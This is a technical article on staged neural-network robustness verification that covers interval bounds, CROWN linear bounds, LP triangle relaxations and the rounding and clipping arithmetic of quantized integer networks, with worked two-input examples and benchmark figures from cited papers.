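# Designing a staged robustness verifier: interval bounds, linear-programming relaxation, exact evaluation and enumeration of small input spaces

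## What a verifier decides, and for which network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody ran, and an image classifier that does well on test data may still change its answer when an adversary alters some pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A robustness verifier is a program that takes a network, one correctly classified input and a limit on how far that input may change, and tries to decide whether any permitted change alters the network's answer.

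In most of the networks in this literature, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a nonlinear function to each result. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReLUs make verification hard because each can be on or off, so the number of combinations can double with every neuron. Verification methods range from bounds that take about as much computation as running the network a few times to searches that may not finish in any reasonable time. A staged verifier applies these methods in order of increasing computation and stops at the first one that settles the question.

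### The property and the three verdicts

The perturbation set contains all the inputs that the property covers. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write it as every x whose distance from a given input x0 is at most ε. If distance means the largest change to any single coordinate (the L∞ norm), the set is a box, and each pixel value in an image can change by up to ε independently of the others.

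For each input, the classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust if the margin is positive for every input in the perturbation set.

A verifier can return "robust", "violated" or "unknown", and the first two need different evidence. A proof of robustness usually rests on a relaxation, an easier problem whose output set R contains every output the network can produce from the perturbation set, and some it cannot. If the margin is positive everywhere in R, it is positive for the network too. If R contains an output with a negative margin, the network may still be robust, because there may be no permitted input that produces that output. Liu and colleagues point out that some solvers return "violated" in this case even though the property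 may hold. A staged verifier should instead return "unknown" and keep any input the relaxation produces as a candidate counterexample to test on the deployed network.

Running the network on a single concrete input proves a violation if the margin is zero or less, however the verifier found that input. Positive margins prove robustness only if the verifier has run every input in the perturbation set, which is feasible only when the set is small. Liu and colleagues dismiss exhaustive checking because the input space is effectively infinite, which is true for real-valued inputs but not for some integer ones.

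The field's annual competition builds the same asymmetry into its rules. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that when tools disagree, the burden of proof lies on the tool that reports a violation. The organisers run its counterexample through onnxruntime, a standard program for executing networks, and ignore the output the tool recorded. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. Under those rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score only when the guess is more than about 94% likely to be right.

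A verifier is sound if it never reports "robust" when a counterexample exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides between "robust" and "violated". Authors define completeness differently, however. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it confirms every property that is true. By that definition, an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete but not sound.

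Complete verification remains hard when the network is quantized. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that verifying properties made of linear constraints is NP-complete at fixed integer precision, just as it is with exact rational weights. No known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

### What an integer network computes

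Phones and embedded chips often run a quantized network, whose weights and activations (the values that pass between layers) are low-bit integers. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the scheme that Google adopted in TensorFlow Lite, its software for running networks on such devices. A stored integer q stands for the real number

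r = S(q − Z),

where the scale S is the size of one step and the zero point Z is the integer that stands for exactly 0. Networks pad the edges of images with zeros, so zero needs an exact representation.

For example, a neuron might have two inputs with scale 0.1 and zero point 128. Their stored values, 138 and 118, represent 1.0 and −1.0. The weights have scale 0.02 and zero point 0, so their stored values, 50 and −30, represent 1.0 and −0.6. The hardware subtracts the zero points, multiplies, and adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator: 50 × 10 + (−30) × (−10) = 800. One unit of the accumulator represents 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The bias uses the same unit, so a bias of 0.03 is added as 15, and the total is 815, which represents 1.63.

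The next layer takes 8-bit integers with a different scale, say 0.05. The hardware therefore multiplies the total by M = 0.002/0.05 = 0.04, which gives 32.6. It then rounds this to 33, adds the output's zero point, here 0, and clips the result to the range of the integer type, 0 to 255. The stored 33 represents 1.65, so an error of 0.02 passes to the next layer.

When the zero point is 0, clipping at 0 has the same effect as the ReLU. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) first write the two operations separately and then merge them into one clip. Clipping also imposes an upper limit, which an ordinary ReLU does not have. In the example, no activation can exceed 255 × 0.05 = 12.75, even if the real-valued model would compute a larger value. The limits also depend on the format. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*,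 for the successor to TensorFlow Lite, uses signed integers from −127 to 127 for weights and from −128 to 127 for activations.

Rescaling rounds twice, which a verifier can easily get wrong. M is a fraction, and integer hardware cannot multiply by it directly. Jacob and colleagues write it as M0/2^n with M0 between 0.5 and 1, multiply by a stored integer version of M0, and then shift the result n binary places to the right, rounding after each operation. Suppose the accumulator holds 6, M0 is 0.83 and n is 1. The product 4.98 rounds to 5, the shift gives 2.5, and 2.5 rounds up to 3. The exact value is 2.49, which rounds to 2, so a verifier that models the layer as one rounding of an exact product is off by a whole step.

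A rounding rule must also cover ties, which are values exactly halfway between two whole numbers, and implementations differ on how to round them. Jacob and colleagues wanted to round ties away from zero, but found that the ARM processor's rounding shift rounds them upward. For example, it turns −12/8 into −1 instead of −2. This upward bias reduced accuracy enough that they added arithmetic around the instruction to correct it. ONNX's *QuantizeLinear*, an operator in a widely used exchange format for networks, rounds ties to the nearest even integer. Developers at the Eclipse Foundation found both rules in a single toolchain. The simulation of the quantized network rounded ties to even, while the integer version used a bit shift that rounded them upward. They say that ties are common in such networks.

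Alsmann and colleagues make the rounding and overflow rules part of the definition of the arithmetic, and a verifier's specification should do the same. Their formal network rounds after every addition and multiplication, whereas the network of Jacob and colleagues sums the products exactly and rounds only when it rescales. A theorem or an encoding for one must therefore be adapted before it applies to the other.

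The network picks the class with the top score, so ties matter here too. Real-valued scores seldom tie, but eight-bit scores often can, and two scores that both hit the upper clip are equal even if the totals behind them were far apart. Liu and colleagues require the correct class to win strictly, Szász and colleagues let a tie pass, and Huang and colleagues require only that the top-class function return the right label, which leaves tie-breaking to the code. The strict rule is the safe default, but it flags some inputs on which the deployed code would have broken the tie correctly. A designer who knows how the code breaks ties can use a more exact rule. If the code picks the lowest index among equal scores, the correct class has to beat the rivals listed before it and at least match those listed after it.

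### Three networks with the same name

A single trained network exists in at least three versions. The real-valued model is the mathematical function, evaluated in exact arithmetic. A desktop processor or graphics card executes that model in floating point, and the device runs the integer network.

The first two differ because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of operations. In an example from Szász and colleagues, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right in double precision gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may set the order at run time, so Szász and colleagues treat the output as the set of all results the machine could produce and require the property to hold for each of them.

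Integer sums are the same in any order as long as the accumulator does not overflow. Zhao, Liu and Li (2020), in *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks*, list this consistency across platforms as an advantage of integer networks, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to obtain guarantees that hold in deployment. This consistency is a good reason to verify the integer network directly, but it holds only if implementations agree on the rest of the arithmetic. TensorFlow's *quantization spec* accepts that hardware makers may deviate slightly from it, with results that are not bit-exact. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) states that most verification takes place on computers and servers used for evaluation, and that the guarantees can break when engineers port the model to an embedded device.

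A verdict holds only for the version of the network that the verifier analysed. A proof about the real-valued model does not cover the integer network, because quantization can create counterexamples as well as remove them. A verifier that computes in floating point can also introduce errors.

Huang and colleagues note that the perturbation limits must be converted to integers along with the input. If one step of the input is 0.1 and the limit is 0.25, an input that starts on the grid may move two steps either way. Rounding the limit up to three steps keeps any proof of robustness valid, but a counterexample at the third step does not disprove the property because it exceeds the original limit.

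### A two-input example

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the difference concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. The real-valued version allows every value in [−1, 1]. The network computes

y1 = (x1 + x2)/2 and y2 = (x1 − x2)/2,

then g1 = ReLU(y1) and g2 = ReLU(y2). The margin is c − g1 − g2 for a constant c, which one can read as the score of the correct class, with g1 + g2 as the score of its only rival. The integer version rounds y1 and y2 to the nearest whole number, ties upward, before the ReLU. In the terms used above, its weights are 1 and −1, its zero points are 0 and its multiplier is 1/2. The output layer does no rounding, so c may be a fraction. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, likewise round and clip every layer except the last.

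At the input (1, 0), y1 and y2 both equal 1/2. The real-valued version has g1 = g2 = 1/2 and a margin of c − 1. In the integer version, both values round up to 1, so the margin is c − 2.

The real-valued network's margin is at least c − 1 everywhere on the square. The sum g1 + g2 equals the largest of 0, y1, y2 and y1 + y2, and since y1 + y2 is x1, none of the four exceeds 1. With c = 1.5, the real-valued network is therefore robust on the whole square with a margin of at least 0.5, while the integer network has a margin of −0.5 at (1, 0) and is not robust. This difference is due entirely to the tie rule. If ties went to the nearest even integer, as Debbas and colleagues assume, both halves would round to 0 and the integer network would also be robust at c = 1.5. Rounding ties away from zero gives the same margins as rounding them upward, because the two rules differ only at −1/2, where the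 ReLU turns both results into 0.

### The order of the checks

The verifier begins by counting the inputs. The integer example has nine, and running all of them settles the question without any proof technique. A grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which may change by at most one step, has 3^784 variants, a 375-digit number, so the verifier has to reason about many inputs at once. It first tries fast bounds, which may prove robustness, alongside quick attacks, which may find a violation. If neither succeeds, it solves a tighter relaxation, usually a linear program, and runs any resulting candidate counterexample on the exact integer network. Any case still undecided goes to a complete search.

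Existing tools follow roughly this plan. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first simulates a fixed number of inputs, then computes a coarse enclosure of the outputs, then a finer one, and attempts exact analysis last, as its developers describe in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. EQV, a tool by Huang and colleagues, combines a gradient-guided search for counterexamples, interval analysis and an exact integer program. Bounds that fail to prove the property can still show that some neurons are always on or always off, which leaves the integer program fewer cases to consider. On some problems, EQV ran up to 100 times faster than the integer program alone.

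## The first checks: interval and linear bounds

Interval bounds are the fastest way to cover a whole perturbation set at once. The verifier replaces each input with a range, works out the range of every neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it has a range for the margin. If the lower end of that range is positive, the network is robust.

### Interval propagation

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. For a layer with weight matrix W and biases b, the new values are

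μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius adds up worst cases: an input that can move by r_j changes the sum by at most |w_j| r_j, and the extreme occurs when all the inputs push the sum in the same direction. The new range runs from μ' − r' to μ' + r'. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends.

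This form uses two matrix multiplications per layer instead of the four needed to track the two ends directly, so the whole check takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues computed interval bounds for an image classifier with 1.8 million hidden neurons, which was too large for an exact solver to handle in a practical time.

In the two-input example, each input has centre 0 and radius 1. The weights are 1/2 and ±1/2, so y1 and y2 have centre 0 and radius 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1], so g1 + g2 is at most 2 and the margin is at least c − 2. With c = 2.25, the margin is at least 0.25, so the network is robust. The true maximum of g1 + g2 in the real-valued network is only 1, so interval bounds cannot prove robustness when 1 < c ≤ 2, even though that network is robust throughout that range.

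The verifier should bound the margin between two scores directly instead of subtracting one score's range from the other's. Suppose the correct class scores h + 1 and its rival scores h, where h lies between 0 and 10. The separate ranges, [1, 11] and [0, 10], overlap, so they can't show that the correct class always wins, even though the difference is always 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the two classes' rows of the final weight matrix before computing the bound. Using this version in training gave them a small but consistent improvement.

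### Why the ranges become too wide

Interval bounds give the range of each neuron separately, so they lose the dependencies between neurons. In the example, y1 reaches 1 only at the input (1, 1), where y2 is 0. The reachable pairs (y1, y2) fill a diamond of area 2, but the two intervals allow a square of area 4 around it. The bound of 2 comes from the square's corner (y1, y2) = (1, 1), which no input produces.

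The next layer starts from the square, so the error compounds with depth. In a chain of layers without ReLUs that each apply the example's weights, every two layers together halve both inputs exactly, so after ten layers each value lies between −1/32 and 1/32. The interval radius stays at 1 because the absolute weights in each row add up to 1. The intervals are therefore 32 times too wide after ten layers, even though the network is linear and easy to analyse.

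### Intervals on the integer network

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) runs the same check on the integer network itself. After the weighted sum, each layer only rescales, rounds down, clips and applies an activation function. The output of each of these steps never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can apply them to the two ends of a range and get the exact ends of the result, and the bounds lose accuracy only in the weighted sums.

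The argument holds for any rounding rule under which a larger input never gives a smaller output, including rules that round ties upward or to even. It also covers the double rounding of Jacob and colleagues, since each of the two roundings has this property. A verifier can therefore run the device's own rescaling routine on both ends of the interval, without modeling it separately.

Three details can spoil the exactness:

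- An accumulator that overflows may wrap round to a negative number, and then a larger input no longer gives a larger output. For each neuron, |b| plus the sum of |w_j| times the largest possible |x_j| limits every partial sum. If this number fits in the accumulator, no permitted input causes an overflow.
- The centre of an integer range may be a fraction. The range from 3 to 6, for example, has centre 4.5. Storing 2μ and 2r, or the two ends themselves, keeps everything in whole numbers.
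- Graphics cards often compute in 32-bit floating point, which represents every integer exactly only up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million. With weights up to 127 and activations up to 255, a sum of 519 products can exceed that.

With these precautions the verifier's own arithmetic adds no error, so it needs none of the safety allowances that a floating-point verifier does.

In the integer version of the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, and halving gives [−1, 1]. Rounding doesn't change the endpoints, and the ReLU gives [0, 1]. The bound on g1 + g2 is again 2, but this time it is exact because the integer network reaches 2 at the input (1, 0). Interval bounds therefore prove robustness for every c for which the integer network is robust.

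Lechner and colleagues accept an image as robust when the lower bound of the correct score exceeds the upper bound of every rival score. Subtracting each rival's final-layer weights from those of the correct class before computing bounds also works on an integer network, provided the last layer does not round. If it rounds to the nearest integer, a lead of more than one output step before rounding rules out a tie, as long as neither score reaches a clipping limit.

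Lechner and colleagues used these bounds to train two 8-bit image classifiers, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They ran each test image, with a limit of 20 seconds, through a procedure that combines interval bounds with a gradient-guided attack and splits the perturbation set into smaller boxes when neither is conclusive. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The radius is measured in integer steps of the pixel value.

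| Test set and radius | Certified accuracy | Undecided, intervals and attack only | Undecided, with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 98.8% | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| MNIST, 4 | 95.6% | 3.51% | 3.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 80.0% | 3.96% | 3.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 59.8% | 19.23% | 18.51% |

Splitting settled very few additional images, and Lechner and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from training. These figures therefore provide little evidence about ordinarily trained networks, for which intervals can be far too wide. Training for intervals can also fail. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one setting gave a network with 83.1% ordinary accuracy and no certified images. Another gave 39.6% ordinary accuracy and 20.6% certified accuracy at radius 4. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to clipping. The ends of the intervals hit the limits of the integer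 format even where the ordinary activations did not, and beyond those limits the training signal is zero.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds limit each neuron's value with linear functions of the input, so they keep some of the dependence that intervals discard. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN.

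The method needs a range [l, u] for the input y of each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes y on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is already linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier may choose its slope.

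The verifier then works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative, so the expression can only become smaller. Next it writes each y as the weighted sum that produced it, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats these two steps until only the network's inputs remain. On a box with centre x0 and radius ε, the smallest value of a linear function a·x + d is

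a·x0 + d − ε(|a1| + |a2| + …).

In the example, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is g ≤ (y + 1)/2. Both coefficients in the margin are negative, which calls for the upper line twice:

g1 + g2 ≤ (y1 + y2)/2 + 1 = 1 + x1/2 ≤ 1.5.

The terms in x2 cancel, whereas interval bounds would have counted them twice. The real-valued network therefore has a margin of at least c − 1.5, which is 0.25 when c = 1.75. In the chain of ten layers without ReLUs, backward substitution multiplies the matrices together and finds the exact range.

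This proof does not hold for the integer network, whose margin at (1, 0) is −0.25 when c = 1.75. A verifier that applied the real-valued lines to the deployed network would be unsound.

### Choosing the lower line

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues let the slopes differ and proved robustness for distances up to 26% larger. A common rule sets the lower line's slope to 1 when u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between that line and the ReLU.

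A small area does not guarantee a better bound on the margin. With slope 1, the example gives g1 + g2 ≥ y1 + y2 = x1, which can be as low as −1, while intervals give the correct lower limit of 0. Linear bounds are never looser than intervals if every unstable neuron has slope 0 and the ranges [l, u] come from interval propagation, because both lines then stay between 0 and u. With other slopes, either method can give the tighter bound. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, treats a linear bound as a second box around the same neurons and keeps the tighter of the two limits on each side. A verifier can make this comparison at every layer in almost no time.

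### Lines for rounding and clipping

A linear bound for the integer network has to enclose a staircase. Rounding to the nearest integer moves a value by at most half a step, so the simplest enclosure is y − 1/2 ≤ round(y) ≤ y + 1/2. Debbas and colleagues improve on this by enclosing rounding and clipping together in the narrowest possible strip between two parallel lines. For a neuron that ranges from −1 to 1, as in the example, their formula gives

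(2y − 1)/3 ≤ g ≤ (2y + 2)/3.

The strip contains both possible results of a tie, so it is valid for the example's upward rounding. Adding the two upper lines gives g1 + g2 ≤ (2x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 2. The sound linear bound therefore equals the interval bound and the true maximum. For this network, the apparent advantage of linear bounds came entirely from ignoring the rounding.

Lechner and colleagues consider linear relaxations less suitable for quantized networks because of these flat steps. The steps matter more when they are large relative to the neuron's range, since half a step is a large error for a neuron that takes three values but a small one for a neuron that takes 200. Many small errors can still add up as they pass through the later weights.

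The verifier can also prove a margin for the real-valued network and subtract a bound on the quantization error. In the example, rounding changes each g by at most 1/2, so the integer margin is at least (c − 1.5) − 1 = c − 2.5. This bound is sound but weaker than the c − 2 from plain intervals.

Debbas and colleagues focus on the quantization error. They represent each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables between −1 and 1, a form called a zonotope, so neurons that depend on the same input share a variable. They tested this on ten networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, against 0.56 seconds for an older symbolic method. At the smallest radius, the zonotope bounds on the error were also tighter, with an average width of 2.3 against 8.5. At the largest radius they were looser, with a width of 1,108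 against 435. A designer who compares such methods at only one radius may choose the wrong one for another.

### Cost, and networks trained for intervals

For m layers of n neurons, interval bounds take about 2mn² multiplications. Linear bounds take more because the verifier must compute the range of every hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines. If it also uses backward substitution to compute those ranges, it must run a separate pass for each hidden layer, and the total is about m²n³/2. For ten layers of 100 neurons, that is 50 million multiplications, compared with 200,000 for intervals. Even so, Zhang and colleagues handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

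A faster combination takes the hidden-layer ranges from interval bounds and runs a single backward pass for the margins. With ten classes, this pass takes about five times as much computation as the interval bounds. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combines interval and CROWN bounds in a training method called CROWN-IBP, which had lower verified error than the interval-only methods it was compared with. Verified error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or the verifier fails to prove robust.

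Training can make up for much of the looseness of interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained networks using interval bounds, then compared those bounds with an exact solver that fell back on a linear program when it ran out of time. On MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1 and changes of up to 0.3, the verified error was 8.21% with intervals and 8.05% with the solver. On CIFAR-10, it was 68.44% with intervals and 67.96% with the solver for changes of up to 8/255. The gap was larger for changes of up to 2/255, at 55.88% with intervals and 49.98% with the solver, so the slower solver proved about six more images in every hundred robust.

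*Towards Stable and Efficient Training* reports that the 68.44% depended on an extra adversarial term in training. Without that term, the verified error was 73.52% with intervals and 72.91% with the solvers. The network was less robust, but the gap between the methods stayed small.

Gowal and colleagues also warn that training against one verification method tends to produce networks that only that method can verify easily. On an interval-trained network, linear bounds may therefore take longer and prove less than intervals, especially if the slopes of the lower lines are poorly chosen. The designer should measure both methods on the network being verified.

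### Tightening the bounds without starting again

A linear bound that fails on the whole perturbation set often succeeds on part of it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) removes that part and tightens the bounds on what remains. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, and runs mainly inside branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller ones.

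In the real-valued example with c = 1.25, the first linear bound puts the margin at 0.25 − x1/2 or more, which falls to −0.25 at x1 = 1. The bound is positive whenever x1 is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5. On this smaller box, y1 and y2 range from −0.25 to 1, so the upper line becomes g ≤ 0.8y + 0.2. Then g1 + g2 ≤ 0.8x1 + 0.4 ≤ 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.05 and this quick second pass proves the case.

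Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping. For each input, the verifier sets all the other inputs to the values that constrain it least, then solves for the furthest value it could take in a counterexample. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons on the smaller box. In one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds, while recomputing all the bounds took 10 seconds.

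On an integer network, the verifier can also round the new limits inward. With c = 1.75 and the sound lines for rounding, the example's margin is at least 5/12 − 2x1/3, which is positive unless x1 is 1. Clipping therefore leaves three of the nine inputs, including the counterexample (1, 0).

Complete clipping applies the same constraint to each neuron's bound without first enlarging the remaining region to a box. Suppose every remaining input satisfies p·x + h ≤ 0, and the verifier is minimizing a·x + d over those inputs. Adding β(p·x + h) for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression on those inputs, so the minimum of the sum over the box is a valid lower bound. The verifier looks for the β that makes this bound highest. As β varies, the bound changes slope only where a coefficient of x in the sum passes through zero, so the verifier can sort those values of β and find the best one exactly.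 With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so it can stop early.

One round of this procedure took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics card. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 2.47 seconds on the corresponding linear programs with a limit of ten iterations. Gurobi's average error was only slightly smaller, at 0.0007 compared with 0.00085 for the procedure.

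Tighter bounds did not always save time. On the competition's ACAS Xu problems, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 79% and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On nn4sys, a set of problems whose networks are used in computer systems, it cut the subproblems by 52% but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping reduced the time to 151 seconds on ACAS Xu and 1,194 seconds on nn4sys. Zhou and colleagues recommend always using relaxed clipping and, in large networks, reserving complete clipping for the neurons most likely to affect the result.

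*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses a neuron's linear bounds to decide where to cut the perturbation set. Its demonstration network computes the larger of two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1. The true maximum output is 1, but interval bounds give an upper limit of 2 and linear bounds give 1.5. Repeatedly halving the range of x does not prove the maximum of 1, because the ReLU that receives y − x remains unstable. A single cut along x = y makes that ReLU stable on both sides, and linear bounds then give exactly 1.

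Such a slanted cut does not leave a box, so Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, rotates the coordinates and uses a small linear program over the inputs to find the new ranges. On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an older tool that splits one input at a time, in 93.53% of cases. It was faster in only 11.58%, because solving the linear programs took longer than the splits they avoided would have. They suggest running faster methods first and keeping slanted cuts for properties that depend strongly on how several inputs vary together.

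## Linear-programming relaxation: tighter bounds and a candidate

A linear program (LP) finds the smallest or largest value of a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU network almost has this form, because its weighted sums are linear and only the unstable ReLUs need replacing with linear constraints. The previous stage fixes one upper line and one lower line for each unstable neuron before computing the linear bounds. An LP can use two lower lines for the same neuron, and solving it determines which of them matters.

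### Writing the program

The variables are the network's inputs x, the value y of each neuron before its ReLU, and the value g after it. With l and u as the limits already computed for y, the constraints are:

- every input stays within its range in the perturbation set;
- every y equals its weighted sum plus its bias, exactly as in the network;
- g = y if l is at least 0, and g = 0 if u is at most 0;
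- for an unstable neuron, g ≥ 0, g ≥ y and g ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The last three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so this is called the triangle relaxation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits it to Ehlers (2017). The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no other linear inequalities in y and g alone can be tighter.

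The verifier solves one LP for each rival class, minimizing the correct class's lead over that rival, so a ten-class network needs nine LPs. If every minimum is positive, the network is robust. The number of variables and constraints grows linearly with the number of neurons.

### What the solver returns

In the real-valued version of the two-input example, adding the two upper lines again gives g1 + g2 ≤ 1 + x1/2. The LP reaches this limit at x1 = 1, so its minimum margin is c − 1.5, the same as the linear bound.

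The solver also returns a value for every variable at the minimum. With c = 1.25, the minimum margin is −0.25, and one solution has x1 = x2 = 1, g1 = 1 and g2 = 1/2. The network computes g2 = ReLU(0) = 0 at this input, so the verifier discards the hidden values and keeps only the input (1, 1) as a candidate counterexample.

More than one input can attain the minimum. In the example, every point with x1 = 1 does. A simplex solver, which moves from corner to corner of the permitted region, returns (1, 1) or (1, −1). An interior-point solver approaches the minimum from inside the region and tends to stop near the middle, at (1, 0), unless it finishes by moving to a corner. On the integer network with c = 1.25, the margin is 0.25 at both corners but −0.75 at (1, 0), so the choice of solver can determine whether the candidate is a real counterexample.

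LP solvers usually compute in floating point and tolerate small violations of the constraints, so a reported minimum of 0.0000001 does not prove that the true minimum is positive. The verifier can get a safer bound from the multipliers that the solver returns, one for each constraint. It multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results in exact arithmetic. The sum is a valid inequality for any non-negative multipliers, so small errors in them make the bound slightly weaker but still sound. In the example, both upper lines have multiplier 1, and adding them by hand gave the bound of 1.5.

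Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, dealt with numerical problems by setting small values in their convolutional networks to zero. This changes the network, which may be harmless in an experiment that compares methods. But if a verifier does the same, its proof no longer covers the original network unless it also bounds the effect of the change.

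### The gain over linear bounds

The LP does not improve the bound in the example because the margin falls as g1 and g2 rise, so only the upper lines matter, and each triangle has just one. It can improve the bound only when a neuron's lower lines matter. Suppose the margin is g − x/2, where g = ReLU(x) and x is between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0. A linear bound with lower slope 0 or 1 gives −1/2, while the LP uses both g ≥ 0 and g ≥ x and finds 0. A lower slope of 1/2 would also give 0, but the verifier would have to choose it in advance.

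More generally, Salman and colleagues show that CROWN, DeepPoly and several related methods are fast, greedy ways of bounding this LP. If the ranges of the hidden neurons stay fixed, LP duality implies that the best choice of lower slopes gives a bound equal to the LP's minimum. An optimizer that adjusts the slopes can therefore approach this minimum without an LP solver.

To measure the gain, Salman and colleagues solved LPs for every hidden neuron as well as for the margins, which made each triangle as small as this method allows. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table covers an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The first column gives the share of test images that the network misclassifies under a gradient-based attack. The other columns give the share that each method fails to prove robust, including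 images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour per image.

| Training and largest pixel change | Attack succeeds | Exact solver | LP | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against linear bounds, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

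On the first two networks, the LP proved about ten more images per hundred robust than linear bounds did, but it still missed many robust images. On the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved 27 images per hundred that the LP could not, even though it ran out of time on others. On the network trained against linear bounds, the LP gained only one image per hundred, and the exact solver could add fewer than three more.

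Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest pixel change that each method could prove safe, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change that let the attack succeed was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change the LP could certify. The LP may not account for the whole gap, because a stronger attack might have succeeded with a smaller change.

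### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses each ReLU separately, using only the range of that neuron's input. They also prove that the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, in which the ReLUs are still exact, gives the same bound as the triangle LP.

Three things make the relaxation loose. It uses a separate range for each neuron in a layer, even if the neurons cannot all reach their limits together. A loose range in one layer loosens the ranges in the next, and every unstable neuron adds its own error. In the example, the LP allows g1 = g2 = 3/4 at the input (1, 0), where the real-valued network computes 1/2 for each.

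A tighter relaxation can use a neuron's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. In the example, y1 = (x1 + x2)/2 and x1 is at most 1, so y1 ≤ (1 + x2)/2. The right-hand side is never negative on the square, so g1 ≤ (1 + x2)/2 as well. The same reasoning gives g2 ≤ (1 − x2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives g1 + g2 ≤ 1, which is the true maximum, while the triangles give a bound of 1.5.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive all the inequalities of this kind for a ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. There can be exponentially many, so the verifier adds them only as needed. It solves the ordinary LP, finds the inequality that the solution violates most at each neuron, adds these inequalities and solves again. The search at each neuron takes time proportional to its number of inputs. OptC2V, their LP version, does this three times for each bound. FastC2V, which uses no LP solver, puts the new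 inequalities into the backward substitution used for linear bounds.

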